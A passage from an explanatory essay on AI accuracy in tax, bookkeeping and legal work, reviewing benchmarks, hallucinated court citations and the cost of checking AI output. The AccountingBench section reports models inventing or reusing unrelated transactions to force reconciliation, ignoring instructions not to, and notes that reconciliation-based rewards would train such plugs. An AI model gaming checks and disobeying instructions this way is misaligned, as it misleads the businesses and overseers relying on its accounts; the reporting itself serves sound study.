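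Lookup makes stable data much less important for written rules than for forecasting, and the lapses expected from the three properties after each change in the law should mostly affect models that work from memory. But models that look up a rule still have to read and apply it correctly when it is unfamiliar. Kordjamshidi and colleagues found that language models working alone became less reliable when numbers in the statutes or cases changed, while systems that left the reasoning to Prolog held up better. There may also be little to look up at first beyond a new provision itself, because the regulations and rulings that settle its unclear points come later.

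### What errors would cost

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) asked how accurate an automated tax service would have to be to pay for its own mistakes. They tested models on the 100 SARA cases that ask for an amount of tax. Some models computed the amount directly. Others translated the case into a Prolog program, which was then run to get the answer. If the program failed to run, the researchers counted the case as a refusal.

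The researchers then assigned a dollar cost to each outcome, using the real US penalty for substantially understating tax. Suppose a taxpayer owes $20,000. If the system reports $26,000, the error costs the $6,000 overpaid. If it reports $14,000, the penalty is 20% of the missing $6,000, or $1,200. The penalty applies only when the shortfall exceeds $5,000 or 10% of the tax owed, whichever is larger, and the researchers counted smaller shortfalls as costing nothing. A refusal costs $270, the IRS's estimate of what an average American spends on filing, because the taxpayer then has to go elsewhere. The average cost over all the cases is the break-even price, the least a company could charge without losing money if it paid for its system's errors.

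When GPT-5 computed the answers directly, it got 76 of the 100 cases right, at a break-even price of $299 per return. It did best when given the experts' Prolog version of the statutes and five worked examples similar to each case. It then got 86 right and 9 wrong and refused 5, and the break-even price fell to $15.78. The refusals account for $13.50 of that, and the wrong answers for the other $2.28.

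A model that gets more answers right can still cost more. When the models computed directly, OpenAI's o3 got 56 cases right and the older GPT-4.1 got 48. But o3's break-even price was about $6,400, compared with $530 for GPT-4.1, because some of o3's errors were enormous.

The $15.78 estimate is favorable. With only 100 cases, its margin of error is about $10 either way. It leaves out the work of translating the statutes, and the test covers only nine sections of the tax code, which experts had edited to remove ambiguity. The full code is far larger and less tidy, although Han and colleagues' results suggest that models can now do much of the translating themselves, at least from forms.

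### Facts, disputes and liability

A tax program computes correctly from whatever facts it receives. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, tested how models handle missing or contradictory facts. They removed a necessary amount from some SARA cases and added a contradiction to others, for instance by stating that Alice and Bob file jointly in a case where they file separately. The more accurate models usually declined to answer when an amount was missing. When the facts contradicted each other, they gave the original answer 63% to 76% of the time without flagging a problem.

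When the researchers asked the same models to check the facts instead of computing the tax, the models flagged 75% to 83% of these contradictions. Adding this check as a separate step before accepting an answer therefore fixes much of the problem, and it lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most about 5 percentage points.

Facts that the taxpayer never mentions are harder for a model to notice. In the altered cases, it was still clear from the text that Alice had income, so a model could see that something was missing. A forgotten cash job leaves no such sign, and neither does a bookkeeping mistake that still lets the accounts balance. TaxLab's simulated taxpayer tests whether a model asks enough questions, but its answers are accurate, and real clients' answers sometimes aren't.

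Some tax questions have no clear answer even when everyone agrees on the facts. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) examines the tax break for people who sell their home. In its example, a husband has owned and lived in a house for years. His wife has lived there for one year, half the time she needs to qualify fully, when they sell because of a change in her job. The statute sets two limits and applies "whichever is applicable", without making clear which one that is. On one reading, the couple can exclude up to $500,000 of profit from tax. On the other, the limit is $375,000, made up of the husband's full $250,000 and half that amount for the wife.

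A programmer can code either reading, and both programs will run without error. The researchers coded both and had the computer find the cases where their results differ, but that doesn't determine which reading is right. An IRS regulation eventually settled the question by adopting the reading that adds the spouses' separate limits. Until an authority settles such a point, a checker can only apply the reading its author chose. This may be part of why models scored lower on disputes than on calculations in Tax Agent Bench.

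Jurayj and colleagues' price assumes that the company offering the service would pay for its errors, and that using AI to prepare a return is not in itself negligent. US law allows the 20% penalty for negligence as well as for a large understatement of tax. If the IRS or the courts treated reliance on AI as negligent, some of the small shortfalls that the researchers counted as costing nothing would also bring a penalty, and the service would have to charge more even if it were just as accurate.

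## Accounting: books that balance but may be wrong

Most of the figures a business enters into a tax program come from its books. Bookkeeping seems even easier to check automatically than tax, because merchants built checks into it more than 500 years ago.

In double-entry bookkeeping, the bookkeeper records every transaction in at least two accounts, with equal debits and credits. When a bakery pays $500 for flour, the bookkeeper debits the flour account, which raises it by $500, and credits the cash account, which lowers it by the same amount. Total debits must therefore equal total credits, so typing $500 on one side and $50 on the other makes the totals differ. The books must also agree with the bank's records. If the books show $20,000 in cash and the bank statement shows $19,400, the bookkeeper has to explain the $600 difference, a step called reconciliation. A computer can make both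 checks in a moment.

Books can balance even when an entry is wrong. Suppose a company pays $12,000 on January 1 for a year's software subscription. Under accrual accounting, a cost belongs to the period that benefits from it, so only $1,000 is a January expense. The other $11,000 is a prepaid expense, an asset that shrinks by $1,000 a month. A bookkeeper might record the whole $12,000 as a January expense, and the books would still balance.

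| | Spread over the year | Booked wholly in January |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| January expense | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| Prepaid expense on January 31 | $11,000 | $0 |
| Do debits equal credits? | Yes | Yes |
| Does cash agree with the bank? | Yes | Yes |

If the company really made $8,000 in January, its books now show a loss of $3,000, and a bank considering a loan in February would see that loss. Each later month looks $1,000 too profitable, so the yearly total comes out right. If the company had bought the subscription on July 1, its figures for the calendar year would also be wrong, by $6,000.

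*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI model made a similar mistake. A law firm had paid $23,500 to outside attorneys for work on a client's case. The firm booked this as an ordinary expense, but it should have recorded it as an advance to the client, which is an asset. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 compared the firm's list of client advances with the matching account in the ledger, found zero in both, and reported that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment. The two records agreed because the firm had left the $23,500 out of the account. The model never opened the document that showed how to treat the fees.

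### Keeping a real company's books

In 2025 Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, tested whether models could keep a company's books month after month. The test, AccountingBench, used a year of records from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared the models' balances with a CPA's. Team members wrote on the forum Hacker News that they gave the models the company's list of accounts and eight months of past transactions, which showed how the company usually classified costs. The models could also search the data and write their own programs. They started each month with an empty working memory but could look up their earlier decisions and comments. They had to pass reconciliation checks before continuing.

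After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Claude and Grok 4 stayed about as accurate as a CPA for the first few months. By the end, the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Penrose ran each model three times and charted only the most accurate run, so a typical run was probably less accurate.

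The team said the models started well because they could copy the treatment of similar past transactions and because the opening balances were correct, which made discrepancies easier to trace. Later, a model might find that its opening bank balance differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. It would then either do nothing or enter the new month's transactions without removing duplicates, so the next month began with worse figures.

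When the accounts would not reconcile, models sometimes invented transactions or used unrelated ones to cover the difference. "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference," one wrote in its log. The team had explicitly told the models not to do this, which helped at first, but eventually the models ignored the instruction. Claude's stubs in the Bun port were a similar trick, but other copies of Claude were reviewing that work.

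Human bookkeepers do this too, and accountants call the made-up entry a plug. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, advises reviewers looking for AI errors in financial models to check that a balance sheet "has not been forced to balance with a plug."

A member of the Penrose team thought accounting was well suited to reinforcement learning because developers can easily score the intermediate steps. But if the score came from reconciliation, a plug would score as well as a correct entry, and training would reward wrong entries that pass the check.

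### How errors build up

Suppose a bookkeeper, human or AI, has a 1% chance each month of making an error that stays in the books. The chance of getting through a year without one is 0.99^12, or about 89%. At 5% a month it is 0.95^12, or about 54%, so an accountant with 100 clients at that rate would expect about 46 of them to have a lasting error by the end of the year. A reviewer who caught four out of every five errors before the books closed would cut the monthly rate from 5% to 1%.

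Some errors correct themselves, like the subscription mistake, which shrinks by $1,000 a month and is gone by December. But if the bookkeeper records a sale twice, the amount customers owe stays too high until someone notices that the second payment will never come. Debits still equal credits, and the bank account isn't involved.

The calculation also assumes that an error in March does not make one in April more likely. In AccountingBench, a wrong opening balance led the models to make more errors, so the ledgers got worse faster than a constant monthly risk would suggest.

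### Newer models on shorter tasks

The 2026 tests use newer models but shorter tasks, so they don't measure whether errors still build up over a year. Mercor, a company that hires experts to write tests for AI, built APEX-Accounting with the finance software company Ramp. The test has 160 tasks set in 10 invented companies, each frozen at the end of one month. Accountants wrote a rubric for each task, with an average of about 14 pass-or-fail criteria, and a model grades the work against it. In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 later reached 61.8%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now describes a set of 100 tasks, so future scores may not be comparable with these.

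Benchek and colleagues also had nine models attempt every task eight times. The most successful model got 21.5% of the tasks completely right at least once, but no model got more than 2.6% right all eight times. The figures are low partly because the researchers chose tasks on which three earlier models had done badly.

They also classified 74 failures by the three best models. None came from misusing the software, and most came from faulty reasoning. For example, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as written permission from a donor and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted, in an entry that still balanced.

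The model judge is a good but imperfect checker. On 1,687 criteria that three experts had also graded, its grades matched the majority's 97.1% of the time. It wrongly passed 28 of the 867 criteria that the answers had not met, or about 3%. The experts were unanimous on only 89% of the criteria.

Models do much better when the tasks are simpler. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a Mercor study in which 12 licensed CPAs, averaging about five and a half years of experience, worked through simplified versions of four of the tasks and scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, compared with meeting 54.5% of the criteria on the full benchmark. It never took more than 10 minutes on the simplified tasks, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Each criterion met cost $0.21 with the model and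 $10.35 with an accountant.

The comparison puts the accountants at a disadvantage. Mercor's experts originally designed the tasks to trip up AI models, and one overlooked number could spoil many later answers. The experts expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and did not know the companies. Barton says the tasks tested what models do best, such as searching through files and following detailed instructions, and left out work such as dealing with clients.

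A consistency check can both help and harm a model's accounting. In *FinBalance* (2026), models had to produce a balance sheet from a set of business documents, some of which contradicted one another. The best of six models got the balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time. When models received feedback from an ordinary accounting program on the differences it found in their balance sheets, the share that were exactly right rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But smaller models became worse at spotting contradictions in the documents, by 13 to 52 points, which may be because they concentrated on making the totals match.

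*FinBalance* also includes a generator that makes new cases with known answers, as TaxLab does for tax. Developers could therefore score a model on whether an invented company's books are correct. For a real company, the only correct books to compare with are the ones an accountant has prepared.

### Routine entries and unusual ones

Many ledger entries repeat. A company pays rent, wages and electricity every month, and the right account for this month's rent is almost certainly the one the bookkeeper used last month. Past ledgers are therefore good training data for such entries, and good reference material for a model that can look them up.

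Digits, an accounting software company, has tested how well models classify transactions. In its 2025 test, none of 19 general-purpose models correctly classified more than 70% of 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses. In a newer test, the best model got 81% right, and 87% with extra tools and context. The two tests may differ in difficulty, and Digits sells a system that competes with these models. Digits also found that the same supplier can need different treatment in different accounts. A payment to Uber might be staff travel in one and part of the cost of serving customers in another.

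When the work is mostly routine and the facts are complete, an inexpensive model can get very close to the right answer. In *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, Kurkiewicz (2026) used an open model to prepare one quarter's return for value-added tax (VAT), a British sales tax, for Kurkiewicz's own small company. The model entered 59 transactions in 68 minutes for $2.73, and the net VAT was 7 pence off, though a net figure can hide errors that cancel each other out. People had done part of the job beforehand by finding the invoices and writing notes on anything the documents did not explain.

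A company's first lawsuit or takeover has no precedent in its own ledger. Young companies often raise money through SAFE notes, contracts that give an investor shares later, and a model that treats the money as ordinary income would greatly overstate the company's earnings. AccountingBench found that models classified such items much better after being told that the company was a startup. Unusual entries are often the largest, and they can account for most of the errors even when there are few of them. If a model gets 99.5% of a month's 970 routine entries right but only 70% of its 30 unusual ones, it makes about 5 errors on the routine entries and 9 on the unusual ones.

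### What the rules leave to judgment

The rules for classification and reconciliation are mostly written down, as are the accounting standards, but how a rule applies can depend on a fact about the business. In AccountingBench, Claude recorded a web-hosting bill as a software subscription instead of as a cost of the service the company sold. That error leaves profit unchanged but makes the service look cheaper to provide. A forum user objected that an accountant would have asked the company what the supplier did. The team replied that the past entries showed how to treat such costs. Benchek and colleagues left out every task that needed a person's help, so their benchmark doesn't test whether a model can detect when it needs to ask.

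Other parts of accounting require judgment. Suppose customers owe a company $500,000. The manager expects 2% of it to go unpaid and the accountant expects 5%, so their estimates of profit differ by $15,000, but the books balance either way. Past defaults are useful evidence unless a recession has just begun, and the company finds out how much customers fail to pay only after it has published its accounts.

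Accountants must also decide which errors matter. An error is material if it could change the decision of someone who relies on the accounts. A common starting point is 5% of profit before tax, which is $20,000 for a company earning $400,000. By that measure the $11,000 subscription error would not matter, but it might if the company's loan required a profit every month.

Sometimes an accountant has to decide whether to believe a client. An owner may say that a $30,000 payment to a cousin was for consulting, and produce an invoice. The invoice, the ledger and the bank record all match, but there may have been no consulting. Human auditors are not especially good at judging such claims either, according to the research that Kahneman and Klein drew on.

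An audit adds evidence from outside the books, and the auditors who sign it can be held responsible. Auditors count stock, trace a sample of entries back to contracts, and ask banks and customers to confirm balances. They then give an opinion on whether the accounts are fairly stated in all material respects. The opinion provides a high level of assurance but doesn't guarantee that every entry is right, and auditors do miss errors. If they were careless, investors can sue the firm, and regulators can fine the people who signed or bar them from practice.

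An AI model can't lose a license or pay damages, so a more accurate model would not remove the need for an accountant's signature. It could still reduce the number of people who do the work behind that signature. Many small companies never have an audit, so an error in their books may go unnoticed until a lender, a buyer or the tax authority looks closely.

### Accountants who work with AI

The best evidence from practice comes from *Human + AI in Accounting*, for which Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and, with a company that sells AI accounting software, analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms. Accountants who used AI increased their weekly client support by 55%. They shifted about 8.5% of their time, or nearly three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. They closed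 the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers contained 12% more detail.

These gains may not all come from AI, because the firms chose whether to adopt it and well-run firms may have done so sooner. To address this, Choi and Xie registered an experiment in which some of about 300 accountants would have AI assistance and others would not. The survey has a similar weakness because nearly all the respondents already used the partner company's software, as *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) points out. Even so, the average respondent used AI only a few times a week and about 10% used it daily, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting*. CFO Dive reports that 62% worried about errors.

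The software showed how confident it was in each suggestion, and senior accountants stepped in when its confidence dropped. Junior accountants more often accepted suggestions that the software had flagged as uncertain, and they gained less from it, according to Stanford's business school. If a junior approves whatever the software suggests, human review adds little to the automatic checks.

Evidence on hiring is thinner. In an article on entry-level accounting jobs, Fortune (2026) reported that a survey by BambooHR, a personnel software company, found employers making three senior hires for every entry-level one. The survey covered small and midsize American businesses in general, so the ratio may not hold for accounting firms. The survey also does not show that AI is the reason. BambooHR's chief financial officer, Justin Judd, said that companies used to have a fairly clear idea of what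 junior accountants and analysts would do, such as data entry and building simple financial models.

The senior accountants who caught the software's doubtful entries presumably learned what a correct ledger looks like by keeping one themselves. AI now does more of that routine work, and MIT Sloan asks in its summary of Choi and Xie's research how organizations should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI.

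## Law: written rules without an agreed right answer

A program can test whether an accountant's books balance, but not whether a legal brief, the written argument a lawyer files with a court, is a good one. Otherwise law looks like an easy field for AI, because a model has an enormous amount of text to learn from, including published statutes, opinions in which judges explain their decisions, and business contracts.

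Much of this text is hard to obtain. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025), in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, explain that court records are spread across many separate collections, some of them commercial, and that some records are blurry scans. A model also needs data on what happened to each opinion later, because a case that fits the question perfectly is of little use if a higher court has since overruled it. Better data collection could solve these problems, but it would not settle what makes a brief good.

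### Four questions about one lawsuit

Suppose a tenant sues a landlord to get back a $3,000 deposit. The tenant's lawyer writes a brief that cites an earlier case and relies on a clause in the lease. Someone checking the lawyer's work could ask four questions:

| Question | Who or what can answer it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited case exist? | A database | Seconds |
| Does the lease set a deadline for returning the deposit? | A careful reader, who can point to the words | Minutes |
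| Is the argument sound? | Experienced lawyers, who may disagree | Hours |
| Was it wise to sue instead of settling? | Perhaps nobody, even after the verdict | Unknown |

The second question is easier to check when the answer is yes. For example, a company's buyer may want to know which of its contracts the other side could cancel after the sale. One contract may have a section headed "Change of Control". Another may say only that a merger counts as a transfer and that any transfer needs consent, which has much the same effect. If a model points to these words, a lawyer can confirm them in a minute, but if it reports that a contract has no such clause, the lawyer has to read the whole contract to be sure.

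Koenecke and colleagues separate legal tasks, such as reviewing documents, from legal judgments, such as whether a client would be breaking the law. They expect AI to do well at simple labeling, such as sorting cases by area of law. Picking out the contract provisions that need a specialist is harder, partly because experts dispute the answers. Members of the public have more trouble than experts judging AI's legal advice. They usually can't tell whether it is any good, whereas they can try a restaurant that AI recommends.

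### Research questions with agreed answers

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can answer legal questions on which attorneys agree. Fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions about US law, spending about four hours on each. In one published question, a Virginia trucking company chose two refrigerated trailers, which a finance company bought and leased to it. The refrigeration failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the trucking company stopped making lease payments. It had no right to stop, because Virginia's commercial code makes a business's promise to pay irrevocable once it accepts the goods under this kind of lease.

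An AI agent had up to three hours per question to search the web and a database of court opinions. A model judge then graded the answer against a rubric averaging about nine criteria. A fully correct answer had to meet all of them and cite valid sources. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of 13 models, earning 85.4% of the available points but getting only 42.9% of the questions fully right. Without search tools it got 8.7% right, so most of its success came from looking up the law. Across all models, 4.3% of answers met every criterion but failed because a link was invalid or did not lead to the cited authority.

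Scores have risen since. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), whose public ranking uses 208 questions, gives Claude Opus 4.8 43.75% and the best model in November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 55.77%. But a model that is better at mathematics is not always better at legal research. GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed the hardest level of FrontierMath, scored 39.42%, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.08%. The older model also used about five times as much text per question, which may explain part of the difference.

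The hardest questions required models to reconcile several authorities, such as courts that had reached opposite conclusions. The models got 20.7% of these fully right, compared with 28.4% of all questions, and every model did worse on them than on the rest. On questions about whether a rule was still good law, they scored 27.3%, close to the average. As in tax, a change in the law matters less when a model can look it up. Models did best on health law (48.8% on average) and worst on family law (15.9%). This may be because health questions more often depend on detailed federal regulations, while family law differs from state to state, but Vals AI did not test that explanation.

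The attorneys had chosen these questions because the answers were objective enough for lawyers to agree on, but graders still sometimes disagreed. Three attorneys marked the same 341 criteria and agreed 83.4% of the time. The model judge matched the majority's verdict slightly more often, 87.4% of the time. But it passed about 19 of the roughly 110 criteria that the majority had failed, or 17%. In the accounting benchmark from Mercor and Ramp, the model judge wrongly passed only about 3%. A false acceptance rate of 17% would be a serious problem in training.

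Drozdov and colleagues did not have lawyers answer the questions, so their scores don't show how AI compares with people. An earlier Vals AI study included lawyers doing traditional research, and three legal AI products and ChatGPT matched or exceeded their accuracy, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*.

### Memos, contracts and filings

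Law firms also need finished documents. Harvey, which sells them AI software, built its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) from the kind of work a partner gives a junior lawyer. According to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, practicing lawyers broke real client matters into tasks and wrote criteria for what a partner or client would check. In one task, the agent reads a set of contracts for an acquisition and reports on every change-of-control and transfer provision. The agent passes only if its work meets every criterion.

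Two organizations run the benchmark on Harvey's 120 private tasks. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) uses two model judges and ranks Gemini 4 Argon first, with 27.08% of tasks passed and 96.30% of criteria met. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses three judges and also compares each document with the source files. A task scores zero if the document contains a material hallucination, meaning invented content that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads with 20.8% and met 94.4% of the criteria.

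The large gap between criteria met and tasks passed arises mostly because a model must meet every criterion to pass a task. According to *Parthenon Law* (2026), the median task in the public version of LAB has 57 criteria. A model that met each one 94.4% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 57 only about 4% of the time. The actual pass rate is higher because failures cluster in the hard tasks. If failures were independent, a model would have to meet 98.8% of the criteria to pass half of such tasks.

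The check for invented content appears to matter a great deal for some models:

| Model | Vals AI: tasks passed | Artificial Analysis: score with the check | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.25% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.08% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.25% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Muse Wonder | 23.75% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.00% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

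Qwen 4 Max and Muse Wonder scored less than half as much on the version with the check, while the two OpenAI models, which rarely invented anything, scored about the same on both. Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't fit the pattern, and the two versions also use different judges and software, so the check may not explain the whole gap in scores. Still, a document can include everything a rubric lists and also contain several false statements.

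Rubrics can also be wrong. Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because no agent's answer could have met them. Rubric scores can be used to train AI, so the lawyers who write rubrics may be helping AI learn to do their own work. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse.

Neither benchmark covers the fourth question in the table. Drozdov and colleagues left out strategy, negotiation and client counseling because these have no single correct answer. The high scores for meeting criteria therefore apply only to the parts of legal work for which lawyers could write criteria.

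### Citations to cases that do not exist

The easiest of the four questions is whether a case exists, yet lawyers still get it wrong. In 2025 a lawyer appealed the denial of a Social Security claim in Arizona with a brief that cited 19 cases. The judge found that 12 were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported", according to Cronkite News (2025). Three of them carried the initials of real judges who had never decided such cases.

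Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented content of this kind. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). An October breakdown by the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. People representing themselves filed the false material in 885 of the American cases, and lawyers were involved in 587. Cases involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine and a half months of 2026. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), reported the hundredth suspected or confirmed case in October.

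New cases worldwide have started to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By November 23 he had recorded 117 in the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter, though he may still find more decisions from those weeks. He attributes the decline to better models and tools. In February a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit (2026), had written that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

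Invented citations are also rare compared with the number of lawsuits. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) counts about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million filed in the United States since January 2023, or 1 in 42,000. The true rate is higher, because such counts include a fake citation only if someone notices it and a court mentions it.

The errors are also becoming harder to catch. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes citations to nonexistent cases from those that pair a real case's reference number with another case's name. A database lookup can find both, but finding a wrong page number or an altered quotation requires the text of the opinion. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) notes that many recent errors are false quotations and misstatements of the law. Someone has to read the opinion to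 discover that a real case doesn't support the claim in the brief.

### Why people still file them

A checker helps only if somebody uses it, and many people who represent themselves in court have no subscription to a legal database and may not know that AI invents cases. Courts also tend to be lenient with them. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York state judges were not imposing large fines on non-lawyers for faulty filings.

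Lawyers have fewer excuses, but some trust products sold specifically for legal research. These tools look up real documents before answering, but they still gave false information in response to 17% to 33% of queries in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer versions may do better. In one of Vaquill's examples, a lawyer who filed errors had used CoCounsel, an AI assistant from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw.

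Several people may also handle a brief, and each may assume that another has checked it. US rules make the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it, whatever tool produced the citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware case found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge fined only two of them $3,000, because the third had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for the errors. Courts have also begun to blame opposing lawyers who fail to spot fake citations. In at least two cases, judges refused to award such lawyers fees or other relief, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026).

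Science has a similar problem. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers posted or published in 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist. Preprint sites and journal review caught only a fraction of them, although a reference is about as easy to look up as a court case.

### What checking costs

Catalini and colleagues explain this more generally by comparing the cost of having AI do a piece of work with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost of using AI falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verification falls slowly, if at all, because people can read only so fast. Companies can safely hand work to AI when both costs are low. When the work is cheap to produce but expensive to check, they have an incentive to use it unchecked.

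Suppose a lawyer takes 5 hours to write a brief at $400 an hour, for a total of $2,000. AI can draft it for a few dollars, but the draft cites 40 cases, and the lawyer needs 6 minutes per case to confirm that it exists and supports the claim. That takes 4 hours and costs $1,600, so AI saves about $400. If checking took 7.5 minutes per case, AI would save nothing. If checking took 6 minutes but 45% of drafts needed two more hours of repair, the repairs would cost an average of $360 per brief, leaving almost no saving.

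A lawyer who writes the brief unaided reads the cases along the way, so the original 5 hours already include most of the checking. With AI, reading the cases becomes a separate job, and a lawyer in a hurry can skip it to save another $1,600. Vaquill found a median payment of $3,000 among American cases involving lawyers in which a court ordered one. If that payment were the only cost of being caught, checking would save money only when the chance of being caught was above 53%.

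The real cost can be much higher. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months, and the largest sum in the American cases involving lawyers is $110,204. If getting caught cost a lawyer $50,000 in lost work and reputation, a 3.2% chance of it would make checking worthwhile. But a lawyer may think the risk is even lower, since many drafts contain no invented cases.

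Software can make checking cheaper, and Charlotin has built a program that checks references. If a database confirmed that each case existed and the lawyer needed only 3 minutes per case to see whether it supported the argument, checking would cost $800 and AI would save $1,200. A second AI model could also judge whether the cases support the argument, but Catalini and colleagues warn that two models may share blind spots, so one may approve the other's mistakes. A database lookup avoids this problem because it uses a record of real cases.

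One new state court rule requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist, UNC Law Library reports. Such a rule makes lawyers responsible for checking and makes skipping the check riskier. But checking still takes as many hours, and the lawyer bears the cost of that time.

### Do past decisions predict future ones?

Checking an argument would matter less if a computer could predict how the court would respond to it. The best-known attempt is *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2017), by Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman. Their model combined the votes of many decision trees, each of which classified a case through a series of questions, such as which lower court had decided it and what kind of issue it raised. The model predicted each decision from 1816 to 2015 using only information available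 beforehand, so the study passes the test by date described for weather and share prices.

The model correctly predicted 70.2% of the case outcomes and 71.9% of the individual justices' votes. In recent decades, though, the Court has reversed the lower court in about two-thirds of its cases, so always guessing "reverse" would also have been right most of the time. Over the last century of the data, the model beat the best simple rule of this kind by nearly 5%. Past votes therefore help predict decisions, but most of the model's accuracy comes from how often the Court reverses.

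Later work on the European Court of Human Rights shows how much measured accuracy depends on the choice of test. In 2020 Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling trained models on the text of the court's judgments to predict whether it had found a violation of a person's rights. They balanced the data, so guessing would be right half the time. The models averaged 75%. Accuracy fell to between 58% and 68% when the researchers trained them on older cases and tested them on newer ones. A model given only the judges' surnames was right 65% of the time, but that kind of pattern weakens whenever new judges join the court.

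Even those figures may be too high, because the judges who write a judgment's account of the facts already know the outcome. A lawyer advising a client before the trial has no such document. In 2023, Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and concluded that only about 7% of them actually predicted court decisions. Many of the rest used information from the final judgment, which can reveal the result.

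### The legal singularity

Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto, argued in 2016 that law was moving toward a "legal singularity", in which enough data and better prediction methods would nearly eliminate legal uncertainty. People could find out the legal consequences of an action before taking it, and the remaining disputes would mostly be about facts. Alarie has a commercial interest in the idea because he co-founded Blue J, which sells tax research software. His argument is strongest in areas like tax, where courts have decided many similar cases and the relevant facts can be listed.

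People use predictions to decide whether to go to court, which can make a model less accurate on the cases that judges decide. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes. In 800 the law is fairly clear and a model predicts the winner 95% of the time, and in the other 200 it is right only 55% of the time. If every dispute went to trial, the model would be right in 870 cases, or 87%. Once both sides can see the predictions, most of the clear disputes settle. If 95% of them do, only 40 clear cases and the 200 close ones reach a judge, and the model is right in about 148 of those 240, or 62%. Its accuracy in court has fallen by 25 points even though neither the model nor the law has changed. George Priest and Benjamin Klein described how settlement affects which disputes reach trial in 1984.

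The settlements benefit the people who avoid a trial. But they also mean that the court records used to train the next model contain mostly close cases, and that nobody finds out whether the predictions about the settled disputes were right.

People also change their behavior in response to predictions. If companies learn from a model that courts usually treat workers who own their equipment as independent contractors, they can ask their employees to buy their own tools. Judges may then give equipment less weight, weakening the pattern, much as patterns in share prices weaken once traders act on them. Share prices can adjust in minutes, while a court may take years, so a legal pattern can stay useful for much longer.

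Judges can also change the rule itself. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine that had required courts to defer to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. A model trained on cases from those 40 years would have learned to favor the agencies. It could read the new decision at once, but it would have very few examples of how lower courts apply it. Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou, who edited *Is Law Computable?* (2020), object to the legal singularity for a related reason. They think law adapts to a changing society partly because people can argue for a different reading of it and sometimes win. In a new kind of dispute, the lawyers' arguments help determine the rule, so there is no earlier answer for a model to learn.

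## Translation and copywriting: fast progress without a checker

No one officially decides whether a translated menu or a product description is right. The French phrase "il pleut des cordes" literally means "it's raining ropes," and both "It's pouring" and "It's raining cats and dogs" are good translations. A program that counts the words a translation shares with an answer key would give a lower score to whichever one the key left out. Copywriting, the writing of advertisements and other sales text, has no original to compare with.

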